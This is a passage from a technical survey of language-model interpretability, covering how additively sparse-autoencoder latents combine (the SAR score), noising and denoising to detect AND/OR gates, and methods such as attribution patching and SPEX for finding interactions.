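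The first two rows are from the multiple-choice questions about colours. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons. On the city attributes, the two were within four points of each other on average, and in the best layer the SAE was sometimes a point ahead. On the multiple-choice questions, the neurons led by 6 to 14 points.

Losing to neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs than losing to DAS. We should expect DAS to win because it trains on the variable and the kind of swap used to score it, so its lead over SAEs partly measures the value of that training. Neurons get no such training, and in principle the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. But they reconstruct the activation exactly, which may explain some of their lead over SAEs.

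### When the variable may not be there

The carried digit shows how a low score can result from a wrong hypothesis about the model. In $17 + 25$, the units add to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and answers 42. In $30 + 47$, it carries 0. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the carried 1 in the first sum with that 0 should make it answer 32. Every method performed at about chance level on Gemma, and there were only faint signs of success on Llama.

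Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. Since DAS failed on Gemma as well, we can't blame the SAE for its failure there. But we can blame it for its lower score on the position of the right answer, where DAS reached 93% in Gemma's best layer and the SAE reached 65%.

RAVEL has a subtler version of the problem. None of the five supervised methods Huang and colleagues examined could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. If a model works out the language from the country, changing the country from France to Japan should change the language too. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, even though the analyst had found the variable the model uses.

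### Newer results

New methods can outperform DAS on some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS and raised its average accuracy on Llama from 75 to 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries. The one new method tried on the carried digit did no better than DAS. Because the new methods are nonlinear, Arad and colleagues call for further checks that the variables are really in the model.

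Another method improved on SAEs without learning its parts from labels. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. They then use a trained mask to select among these parts, as *MIB* does for SAEs. On Gemma, the method scored 85.7 for continents, compared with 71.7 for the SAE and 84.2 for DAS. For the position of the right answer, it scored 80.2, compared with 64.9 for the SAE and 92.0 for DAS.

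So unsupervised training alone does not explain the SAEs' low scores. For the city attributes, using only the centres worked about as well as the full method, which suggests that the model groups cities into regions that a sum of separate directions describes poorly. For the position of the right answer, using only the centres cut the score to 39, so this variable depends on variation within regions.

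### Scores that random dictionaries can match

Small score differences on these tests can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran RAVEL five times on one Gemma SAE with different random seeds. The overall score, about 0.71, varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be reliable. For the cause score, the difference would have to be 0.075. When Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, a different variant had the best cause score for each of three training seeds.

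Even a stable score may not distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values scored 0.73 on RAVEL, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. This may be because the Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents for an activation of 2,304 numbers, so a selection step guided by labels could find a useful set even among poor latents.

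Makelov and colleagues got the opposite result. An SAE whose decoder they froze at random directions did significantly worse at control than a trained one. Their edits could change only a few latents, so the selection could do much less to make up for a bad dictionary. The two experiments also differ in model, task and training data, so the limit on latents may not fully explain the difference in results. Running RAVEL with the same limit on trained and random SAEs would be an easy way to check.

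## Measuring how far feature effects add up

RAVEL and the control test on names work only for variables that researchers already know, such as a city's continent, and nobody has a list of variables for most of what a language model does. Additivity is easier to test because it requires only an SAE and an output to measure. We measure the effects of several latents separately, then check whether the sum of those effects predicts the latents' joint effect. Ma and colleagues turned this check into a score, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), and measured it on seven language models.

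### Removing latents in random combinations

For each prompt, they took the activation at one layer and token position and picked the 16 latents with the largest values. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the 16 to keep, with an even chance for each latent.
2. Subtract each of the other latents' contributions, $z_i d_i$, from the original activation.
3. Run the later layers and record one number $g$, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.
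4. Repeat this for 384 subsets, fit a formula for $g$ to 256 of them, and test it on the other 128.

The subtraction does not change the rest of the activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 latents therefore gives exactly the original activation.

The first formula adds up single effects:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of latents we keep. It has 17 coefficients. The second formula adds a coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ for each of the 120 pairs, which counts only when we keep both latents. If $\hat g_r$ is the best possible formula with terms for up to $r$ latents at a time, the residual is

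$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g - \hat g_r)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(g)},$$

with both averages taken over all subsets. A $\text{SAR}_1$ of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variation in the output, and a $\text{SAR}_2$ of 0.01 means that single effects and pairs together explain 99%.

### AND, OR and XOR by hand

Suppose an output is 1 when two latents, "red" and "square", are both present, and 0 otherwise. If the four subsets of these latents are equally likely, the best additive formula starts at $-\tfrac14$ and adds $\tfrac12$ for each latent present. It predicts $-\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, while the actual outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Every prediction is off by $\tfrac14$, so the mean squared error is $\tfrac1{16}$. Dividing this by the output's variance, $\tfrac3{16}$, gives $\text{SAR}_1 = \tfrac13$.

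Ma and colleagues prove a formula that avoids the fitting. Let $\Delta_B g$ be the mixed difference for a set of latents $B$. For one latent, this is the change in output when we add it, and for two it is the mixed difference defined earlier. With an even chance of keeping each latent,

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(g)} \sum_{|B| > r} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]\big)^2}{4^{|B|}},$$

where each average is over the possible states of the latents outside $B$. The variance is the same sum over all non-empty sets, so SAR is the share of the variance that comes from interactions among more than $r$ latents. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) covers the mathematics behind this, in which the sum over sets of size $k$ is the function's weight at level $k$.

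For an AND of three latents, adding the first changes the output only if the other two are present, which is a quarter of the time. Its average effect is $\tfrac14$, so it contributes $(\tfrac14)^2/4 = \tfrac1{64}$. A pair interacts only if the third latent is present, so it contributes $(\tfrac12)^2/16$, which is also $\tfrac1{64}$, and so does the set of all three. There are three single latents, three pairs and one triple:

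| Output | Single effects | Pairs | Triple | $\text{SAR}_1$ | $\text{SAR}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 2/16 | 1/16 | – | 1/3 | 0 |
| OR of two | 2/16 | 1/16 | – | 1/3 | 0 |
| XOR of two | 0 | 4/16 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AND of three | 3/64 | 3/64 | 1/64 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

XOR scores 1 because adding "red" raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the single effects average to zero. SAR also detects an interaction whose sign depends on a third feature. In the earlier example $rs(2t-1)$, the average mixed difference for red and square is zero, but $\text{SAR}_1$ is $\tfrac34$.

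AND and OR get the same score because SAR squares the mixed differences. The fitted pair coefficient is $+1$ for AND and $-1$ for OR, so anyone looking for conjunctions needs the signs of the pair terms as well as the residual.

These signs are easy to misread in removal experiments. Removing either feature alone from a red square lowers the output of an AND by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is half the sum of the separate effects. With an OR, removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. So a drop from joint removal that is smaller than the sum of the separate drops suggests AND, and a larger one suggests OR.

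Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed related latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The effect of removing latents together was 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov concluded that the latents are redundant and that the model has no gates that need several of them at once. But a strict AND gate would give 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples, because removing any one latent would have the full effect, while true backups would give ratios above 1. In GPT-2 small, for example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that removing the heads that copy a name together with their backups has an effect of 1.30, although the separate effects add up to only 0.67. The Geneformer ratios aren't good evidence for AND gates either, because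 Kendiukhov divided each effect by the spread of the data, and effects on that scale need not add even when the raw effects do.

### Small residuals, and what pairs add

Ma and colleagues' main results cover Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. They used layers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% or more of the variation on a typical prompt.

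There can still be a strict conjunction when the residual is this small. Suppose 14 of the latents each add 1 to the output, and the other two together add 1 only when both are present. Each of the 14 contributes $\tfrac14$ to the variance and the AND contributes $\tfrac3{16}$, for a total of about 3.69. The interaction accounts for only about 0.06 of that 3.69, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0.017, even though the conjunction, when it holds, adds as much to the output as any of the 14 latents.

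Pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the held-out subsets, which rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. Rank fidelity was already high without pairs because a formula misorders two subsets only if its errors are at least as large as the difference between their outputs. The improvement was clearer when they used the formulas to pick the subset with the highest output. The single-effect formula's choice fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the range of outputs, compared with 0.5% for the formula with pairs.

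In a control, 120 random three-latent terms replaced the 120 pair terms and did worse in every combination. The number of coefficients therefore doesn't explain the improvement from pairs. This doesn't show that three-way interactions are unimportant, because the control included only 120 of the 560 possible three-latent terms. *ProxySPEX* (2025) gives some independent reason to expect pair terms to capture much of the effect of larger interactions. It finds that when many parts of a language model's input interact, smaller groups of the same parts usually interact as well. The AND of three inputs is an example, and adding pair terms reduces its residual from 4/7 to 1/7.

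The published figures probably understate how much the pairs explain. With $p$ coefficients fitted to $n$ subsets, standard regression theory puts the error on new subsets at about

$$1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}$$

times the error of the best possible formula. With 256 subsets, this factor is 1.07 for the single-effect formula and 2.16 for the pair formula. It also predicts that the pair residual should fall by a factor of 3.34 when the number of fitting subsets rises from 160 to 256, and the reported residual fell by a factor of 3.36. For number comparison in Gemma, the published estimate is that pairs explain 28% of what single effects miss. Correcting both residuals by this rule raises the figure to about 65%.

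### The rotation baseline

Any set of parts has a residual of zero when the later layers are linear, so a low residual may have nothing to do with the SAE. This is one reason to compare the SAE's parts with random ones. Another is that Korznikov and colleagues found partly random SAEs do nearly as well as trained ones on the usual tests.

Ma and colleagues' baseline changes only how the total contribution of the 16 latents is divided into parts. The total, the subspace the parts span and the later layers stay the same. If the columns of $D$ are the latents' contributions, the new parts are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random rotation that leaves the vector $(1, \dots, 1)$ unchanged.

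A case with three latents shows how this can change the residual. Let red, square and large contribute $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and let the output be the sum of $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5)$ over the three coordinates. Each latent adds exactly 1, so SAR is 0. One possible rotation gives the parts

$$(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23), \quad (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23), \quad (\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13),$$

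which still add up to $(1,1,1)$. The output is now $\tfrac23$ with one part, $\tfrac53$ with two and 3 with all three, so each part adds more than the one before. $\text{SAR}_1$ becomes $\tfrac1{37}$, or 0.027, although the network is the same.

In the language models, the SAE latents had a lower median residual than the rotated parts in all 18 combinations, and the rotated residual was typically about twice as large. These are the largest gap in absolute terms, the two smallest and some in between:

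| Model | Task | SAE latents | Rotated parts | Prompts where the SAE is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral | Pronoun choice | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama | Number comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma | Name copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma | Indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral | Number comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

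The last column compares the SAE with the median of eight rotations for each of 100 prompts. On number comparison in Mistral, the SAE does better than the median on barely more than half of the prompts.

Because $Q$ is a rotation that preserves the total, the random removals have the same average and covariance for both sets of parts, so bigger edits can't explain the gap. But some of the gap may come from how the model handles unnatural activations. Removing SAE latents leaves each one at zero or at its original strength, and it might have either value on real text. Removing rotated parts leaves roughly a third of the latents with a negative strength or a strength above their original one.

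The comparison is still better evidence for SAE latents than most of their scores, because the random alternative does clearly worse. But the comparison starts from the subspace that a trained SAE picked out for each prompt, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary with random directions would find equally additive parts. Measuring SAR on Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would test this.

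### Why later layers look more additive

Across three tasks in the three main models, the residual fell with depth in eight of nine cases. In Mistral, the median $\text{SAR}_1$ for name copying was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. In the small model Pythia 70M, it fell from 0.137 to 0.0007 at the last of its six layers, where little more than normalisation and a linear readout remains.

The residual of the rotated parts also fell in later layers in eight of nine cases, so the drop in the SAE residual doesn't show that SAEs find better features there. Fewer nonlinear steps remain nearer the output, and these steps create interactions. The later blocks may also be more linear themselves. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that a linear map explained 17% of the variance in the output of Mistral 7B's first block and 93% in its last. In GPT-2, however, the figure was about 95%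 throughout. The fair comparison is therefore between sets of parts at the same layer, and SAE latents had lower residuals than rotations in all 33 such comparisons.

Near-linearity on ordinary text doesn't guarantee small residuals either, because removing half of the strongest latents can push activations well outside their normal range. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) moved activations step by step from their values on a clean prompt to their values on a corrupted one. The logit's slope at the starting point closely predicted its change a quarter of the way along. At the full distance, the errors were much larger, especially for prompts that the model went on to answer wrongly. These errors grew with depth, which seems to conflict with the trend in SAR. But unlike SAR, Garg and Beck didn't divide the errors by the total change in the output, so the growth could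 be due to larger effects near the output.

Ma and colleagues found a similar dependence on the size of the edit. Subtracting half of each contribution instead of all of it lowered $\text{SAR}_1$ in eight of nine cases. If the response were smooth and nearly linear, we would expect $\text{SAR}_1$ to fall to about a quarter of its original value, because halving the edits halves the single effects but quarters the pair interactions, and SAR compares their squares.

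### The choice of latents and edits

The score also depends on how many latents we include. On number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, $\text{SAR}_1$ rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with twenty. The most active latents aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output most. We also can't detect interactions with latents outside the chosen set, because those latents never change.

The score also depends on how often we keep each latent. If we keep each one half the time, AND and OR both score $\tfrac13$. If we keep each one 75% of the time, AND falls to $\tfrac17$ and OR rises to $\tfrac35$. Removing latents less often stays closer to the original activation, though neither rate is the correct one. Ma and colleagues found that pair terms still improved the rankings at the 75% rate.

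Removing features can also miss interactions. In a blue square, "red" is already absent, so a detector for red squares outputs 0 whichever features we remove. The test would then show no interaction, even though adding "red" would switch the detector on. Other edits are possible, such as adding and subtracting a small amount of a latent's direction, as Guo and colleagues did to measure effects.

Finally, Ma and colleagues edited only one token position in one layer. Later layers may still read the same information from other positions, which would make a latent look less important, or its interactions weaker, than if the edit had removed every copy.

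### Combining steering directions

We can use SAE latents to steer a model, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour. If we choose several directions by testing each one alone, we need their effects to combine predictably.

Ma and colleagues tested this with latents chosen by the method in *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). The method selects latents that are more active when the model answers correctly, and adds each one at its average strength on correct answers. Ma and colleagues took 16 of these latents, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. They measured the model's accuracy with each combination on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

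| Formula | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Single effects explained only about a third of the variation, far less than in the removal experiments. Adding pairs helped a good deal overall, but not in every subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. The extra coefficients increase fitting error, which may explain the fall. The residual is not very precise, since a smaller run with 384 combinations of 16 latents put it at 0.78 for single effects.

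Other work on steering suggests that such failures are common. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) finds that vectors for different attributes combine well when they are nearly perpendicular and less reliably as they become more aligned. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that most ways of combining vectors lose the intended effect by the time they combine four traits.

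But part of the large residual may come from measuring accuracy instead of logits, because an answer counts as correct only when its logit is the highest. If the right answer trails by 3 logits and each of two latents adds 2, the model answers correctly only with both latents, which is an AND with a residual of $\tfrac13$. If the answer trails by 1, the same latents produce an OR. Averaged over the two questions, accuracy is 0 with neither latent, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, which is additive. So the residual for accuracy depends on the mixture of questions as well as on the latents. Measuring the logits for the same combinations would show how much of the 0.64 is due to the model's internal computation.

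### Reconstruction quality and joint effects

Ma and colleagues also checked whether SAEs with better reconstructions had more predictable joint effects. They compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B and looked at two errors of the single-effect formula. Sign error is how often the formula is wrong about whether a removal raises or lowers the output, and selection regret is the shortfall in choosing the best subset. The correlations with each error, over 1,800 measurements per task, were:

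| Task | Sign error: unexplained variance | Sign error: $\text{SAR}_1$ | Regret: unexplained variance | Regret: $\text{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Indirect object | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Worse reconstruction was only weakly associated with worse predictions, and sign error was slightly lower when reconstruction was worse. This fits the earlier argument against judging latents by reconstruction.

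However, the comparison was uneven, because SAR and the two errors come from the same formula and held-out subsets, so we should expect them to be related. The method also keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, which removes the most obvious way for a poor reconstruction to affect the output.

### Factored and composed dictionaries

A low SAR is not enough to choose between "red square" and "red" plus "square". For a network that detects red squares, the single composed latent scores better, with a residual of 0 compared with $\tfrac13$ for the two factored latents. If the network instead reads colour and shape with separate linear neurons, both dictionaries score 0, so SAR does not distinguish them.

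The rotation baseline doesn't help here, because it keeps the number of parts fixed. With two latents, the only rotation or reflection that preserves their sum, other than the identity, is the one that swaps them. For a conjunction, the pair coefficient of the factored dictionary is more informative than comparing residuals, because it shows which two features interact, and its sign shows how.

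## Detecting conjunctions and other interactions

A pair coefficient measures the interaction only between two features we thought to test, and removing features can't reveal a conjunction if one of its features is already absent. Researchers face both problems when they look for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. They deal with the second by patching in both directions, adding features as well as removing them.

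### Noising and denoising

Both directions compare a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. If the behaviour is completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the corrupted prompt could be "The Louvre is in". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the two procedures as follows:

- **Noising** starts from the clean run and gives one part its value from the corrupted run. If the behaviour breaks, the part was necessary.
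- **Denoising** starts from the corrupted run and gives one part its value from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, the part was sufficient.

Their example is a component C that depends on A and B, where only C affects the output. If we write 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one, C takes these values:

| Circuit | Procedure | Before | Change A | Change B | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
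| C = A AND B | Noising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A AND B | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C = A OR B | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we change one part at a time, noising finds both inputs of the AND gate but misses both inputs of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

Denoising can also find a component that merely comes after a gate. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present at that position. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps.

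### The label depends on the contrast

Suppose the clean input to the red-square detector is a red square and the corrupted input is a blue circle. Changing either feature turns the output from 1 to 0, so the detector is an AND gate. If the blue circle is the clean input instead, the behaviour to preserve is an output of 0, which holds as long as the object is still blue or still a circle, so the same detector is an OR gate. Noising in the first case uses the same runs as denoising in the second.

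Other pairs of inputs give different results. With a red circle as the clean input and a blue square as the corrupted one, the output is 0 for both. Noising the shape gives a red square and an output of 1, while noising the colour gives a blue circle and leaves the output at 0. An analyst who ran only this experiment would conclude that the detector's output depends on shape but not colour.

So "AND" describes a network together with a pair of inputs. The mixed difference depends less on which inputs we choose. If we measure the same output each time, it is 1 for the first two contrasts and −1 for the third. Its size shows how strongly the features interact, but we need to know the two inputs to interpret its sign.

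### Why gradients and greedy searches miss gates

Patching each component separately takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates every effect from a single gradient. If patching would change a component's activation by $\delta$, the estimated effect on the output $M$ is

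$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta .$$

Gradient estimates work badly wherever the slope at the starting point differs from the slope further along. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with gates made from ReLUs. Let $x$ be the sum of two attention heads' outputs. An AND gate computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and an OR gate computes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. In the clean run each head outputs 1, so $x$ is 2, where the AND gate has a slope of 1 and the OR gate is flat. The gradient therefore gives the right answer for each AND input and zero for each OR input. In the corrupted run $x$ is 0, where the AND gate is flat and the OR gate has a slope of 1.

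Attention causes the same problem in real models, because a head's attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and one's score is 8 higher than the other's. Two features each add 6 to that lead, and everything else subtracts 4. The weight on the leading position is 0.9997. Based on the gradient, removing one feature should lower the weight by 0.002, but it actually lowers it by 0.12. Removing both lowers it by 0.98.

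Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by a tenth gives a total of 0.01, so the component looks unimportant. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. To check for components that the estimates still miss, they patch random subsets of those that seemed unimportant. This could also reveal an OR gate if a subset contains both of its inputs.

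Greedy searches avoid gradients but have another weakness. They remove one connection at a time and make the removal permanent if the output barely changes. With an OR gate, removing the first input changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second input is now essential, so the search keeps it. The final circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and the search order determines which.

Different runs can therefore return different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common ones, but the extra connections helped on both kinds of token. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits were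 enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers attribute the differences to redundant routes, which a greedy search has to choose between.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Because noising and denoising miss opposite gates, we can classify connections by comparing the two. Chen and colleagues search for a circuit in each direction and give each connection one of three labels:

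| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so changing either one has an effect in both directions.

They tested the labels on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the person who receives something. For each component, they removed one or two incoming connections with the same label and measured the KL divergence at the output, repeating this 30 times. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

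The AND result is the most informative. We would expect a single OR connection to have little effect, because OR connections are by definition the ones that the noising search left out. The ADDER result is only weak evidence that effects add, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two equal, additive effects would produce about four times the divergence of one. This quadratic growth strengthens the AND result, where a second removal added almost nothing.

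The gates also fit what earlier work had found about GPT-2's attention heads. AND gates mostly joined inputs with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that copy the previous token. OR gates almost always joined inputs with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, a type of head that steers later heads away from the repeated name. This suggests that the inputs to an OR gate are backups for each other. These patterns come from one search method applied to one task.

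The classification assumes that the two circuits are the same size. If the noising circuit is larger, it will contain some ordinary ADDER connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will label these AND. But if the sizes are equal, the number of AND labels must equal the number of OR labels, so we can't use the counts to tell which gate is more common. A greedy search will also cause the method to mislabel one input of each OR gate as ADDER, because the search keeps that input in the noising direction and denoising finds it too.

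Chen and colleagues' combined circuits, which add the OR connections that noising misses, reproduced the model's output about as well as circuits found by noising alone. But removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing the noising circuits did, so the combined circuits had captured more of the routes the model can use.

XOR doesn't fit any of the three types. If both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the output is 0 in both runs. Starting from either run, changing one input alone turns the output to 1, so both searches find both inputs and the method labels them ADDER. Changing both inputs together would reveal the mistake, because the output would return to 0.

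### The cost of testing combinations

The surest way to find interactions is to test every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. With $n$ parts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. The 80 latents active at one position make only 3,160 pairs, but still about $10^{24}$ subsets. Ma and colleagues could fit a coefficient for every pair because they limited themselves to 16 latents.

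One shortcut is to estimate interactions from second derivatives. If $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the changes from removing two latents from the same activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, their interaction is approximately

$$\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_j .$$

We can compute $H\delta_j$ with two backward passes, without ever writing out $H$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same trick to correct estimates for single components, by adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the gradient estimate. When $\delta$ is large, they split it into steps and apply the correction at each one. These are the average errors for the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

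| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction can improve estimates for individual heads. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On factual recall, however, most of the error remained, and in Pythia a single correction made the estimates much worse. Second-derivative estimates for pairs would probably fail in the same cases.

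Zhang and Wang did not measure interactions between pairs of components, which they say would take on the order of $n^2$ products. For latents in the same activation, $n$ products are enough, because we can compute $H\delta_j$ once and take its dot product with each $\delta_i$ to get latent $j$'s interaction with every other latent.

A related approach averages second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives one such method, Integrated Hessians, by applying a first-order attribution method twice. But neither approach works for an exact ReLU gate, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined.

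### Recovering a few interactions from many masks

Another shortcut relies on most interactions being close to zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mask parts of a language model's prompt and write the output as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

where $S$ is the set of masked parts and the sum runs over all possible sets $T$. Each coefficient $F(T)$ changes sign whenever we mask an odd number of the parts in $T$. There are $2^n$ coefficients, but if only a few are large, well-chosen masks can find them without testing every set.

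Suppose seven words are numbered 1 to 7 in binary, and only word 5, or 101, has a nonzero coefficient. We first run the model with nothing masked and compare each later run with this one. Masking every word whose first binary digit is 1, which includes word 5, changes the sign of the output. Masking the words whose second digit is 1 doesn't change the sign, and masking those whose third digit is 1 does. If we write 1 for a change and 0 for no change, the three results give 101, the number of the word with the nonzero coefficient.

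Detecting pairs takes more masks than this. Words 5 and 6 as a pair would give the same pattern as word 3, 011, because masking both words cancels the change of sign. Kang and colleagues therefore choose masks using an error-correcting code, which gives small sets distinct patterns. They also group the masks so that large coefficients usually appear one at a time. *ProxySPEX* estimates that finding interactions among up to five of 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs, although there are on the order of $100^5$, or 10 billion, possible interactions. The method works with up to about 1,000 inputs, but can fail if many interactions are large.

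Some of the interactions it found are easy to interpret. In one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Another test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and GPT-4o mini answered it incorrectly 92.1% of the time. The analysis found that a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

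*ProxySPEX* describes a version that needs about a tenth as many runs. It masks random subsets, trains a set of decision trees to predict the output, and reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of its tests. The trees work well because, as mentioned earlier, large interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same inputs. When the researchers removed one member from each of the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. A pure XOR lacks this structure because it has only the pair's coefficient, and the method did worse on simulated functions of this type.

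The same paper applies the method inside a model. The researchers switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on history questions. Testing 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the results to choose which heads to keep. The model was more accurate on new questions with the heads chosen by the interaction method than with those chosen by a method that used only each head's individual effect.

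In *ProxySPEX*, interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, which seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that effects become more additive with depth. But *ProxySPEX* measures accuracy, which can show interactions even when effects on the logits are additive, as in the steering experiment.

### Interactions without a gate

Even an accurately measured interaction may not come from a gate. In the simplest case, B copies A and the output copies B. Removing A, B or both turns the output from 1 to 0, as it would with an AND gate, but nothing in this chain combines two features.

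Chains may explain some of the interactions between attention heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 45 pairs among ten heads in GPT-2 small. The strongest synergy, where two heads achieve more together than separately, was between an induction head and an S-inhibition head. Chen and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads take input from induction heads, so this pair could be two links in a chain. The strongest redundancy was between an induction head and one that detects repeated tokens, so heads that back each other up don't always have the same function. Latents at the same layer and position can't form a chain, which makes their interactions easier to test.

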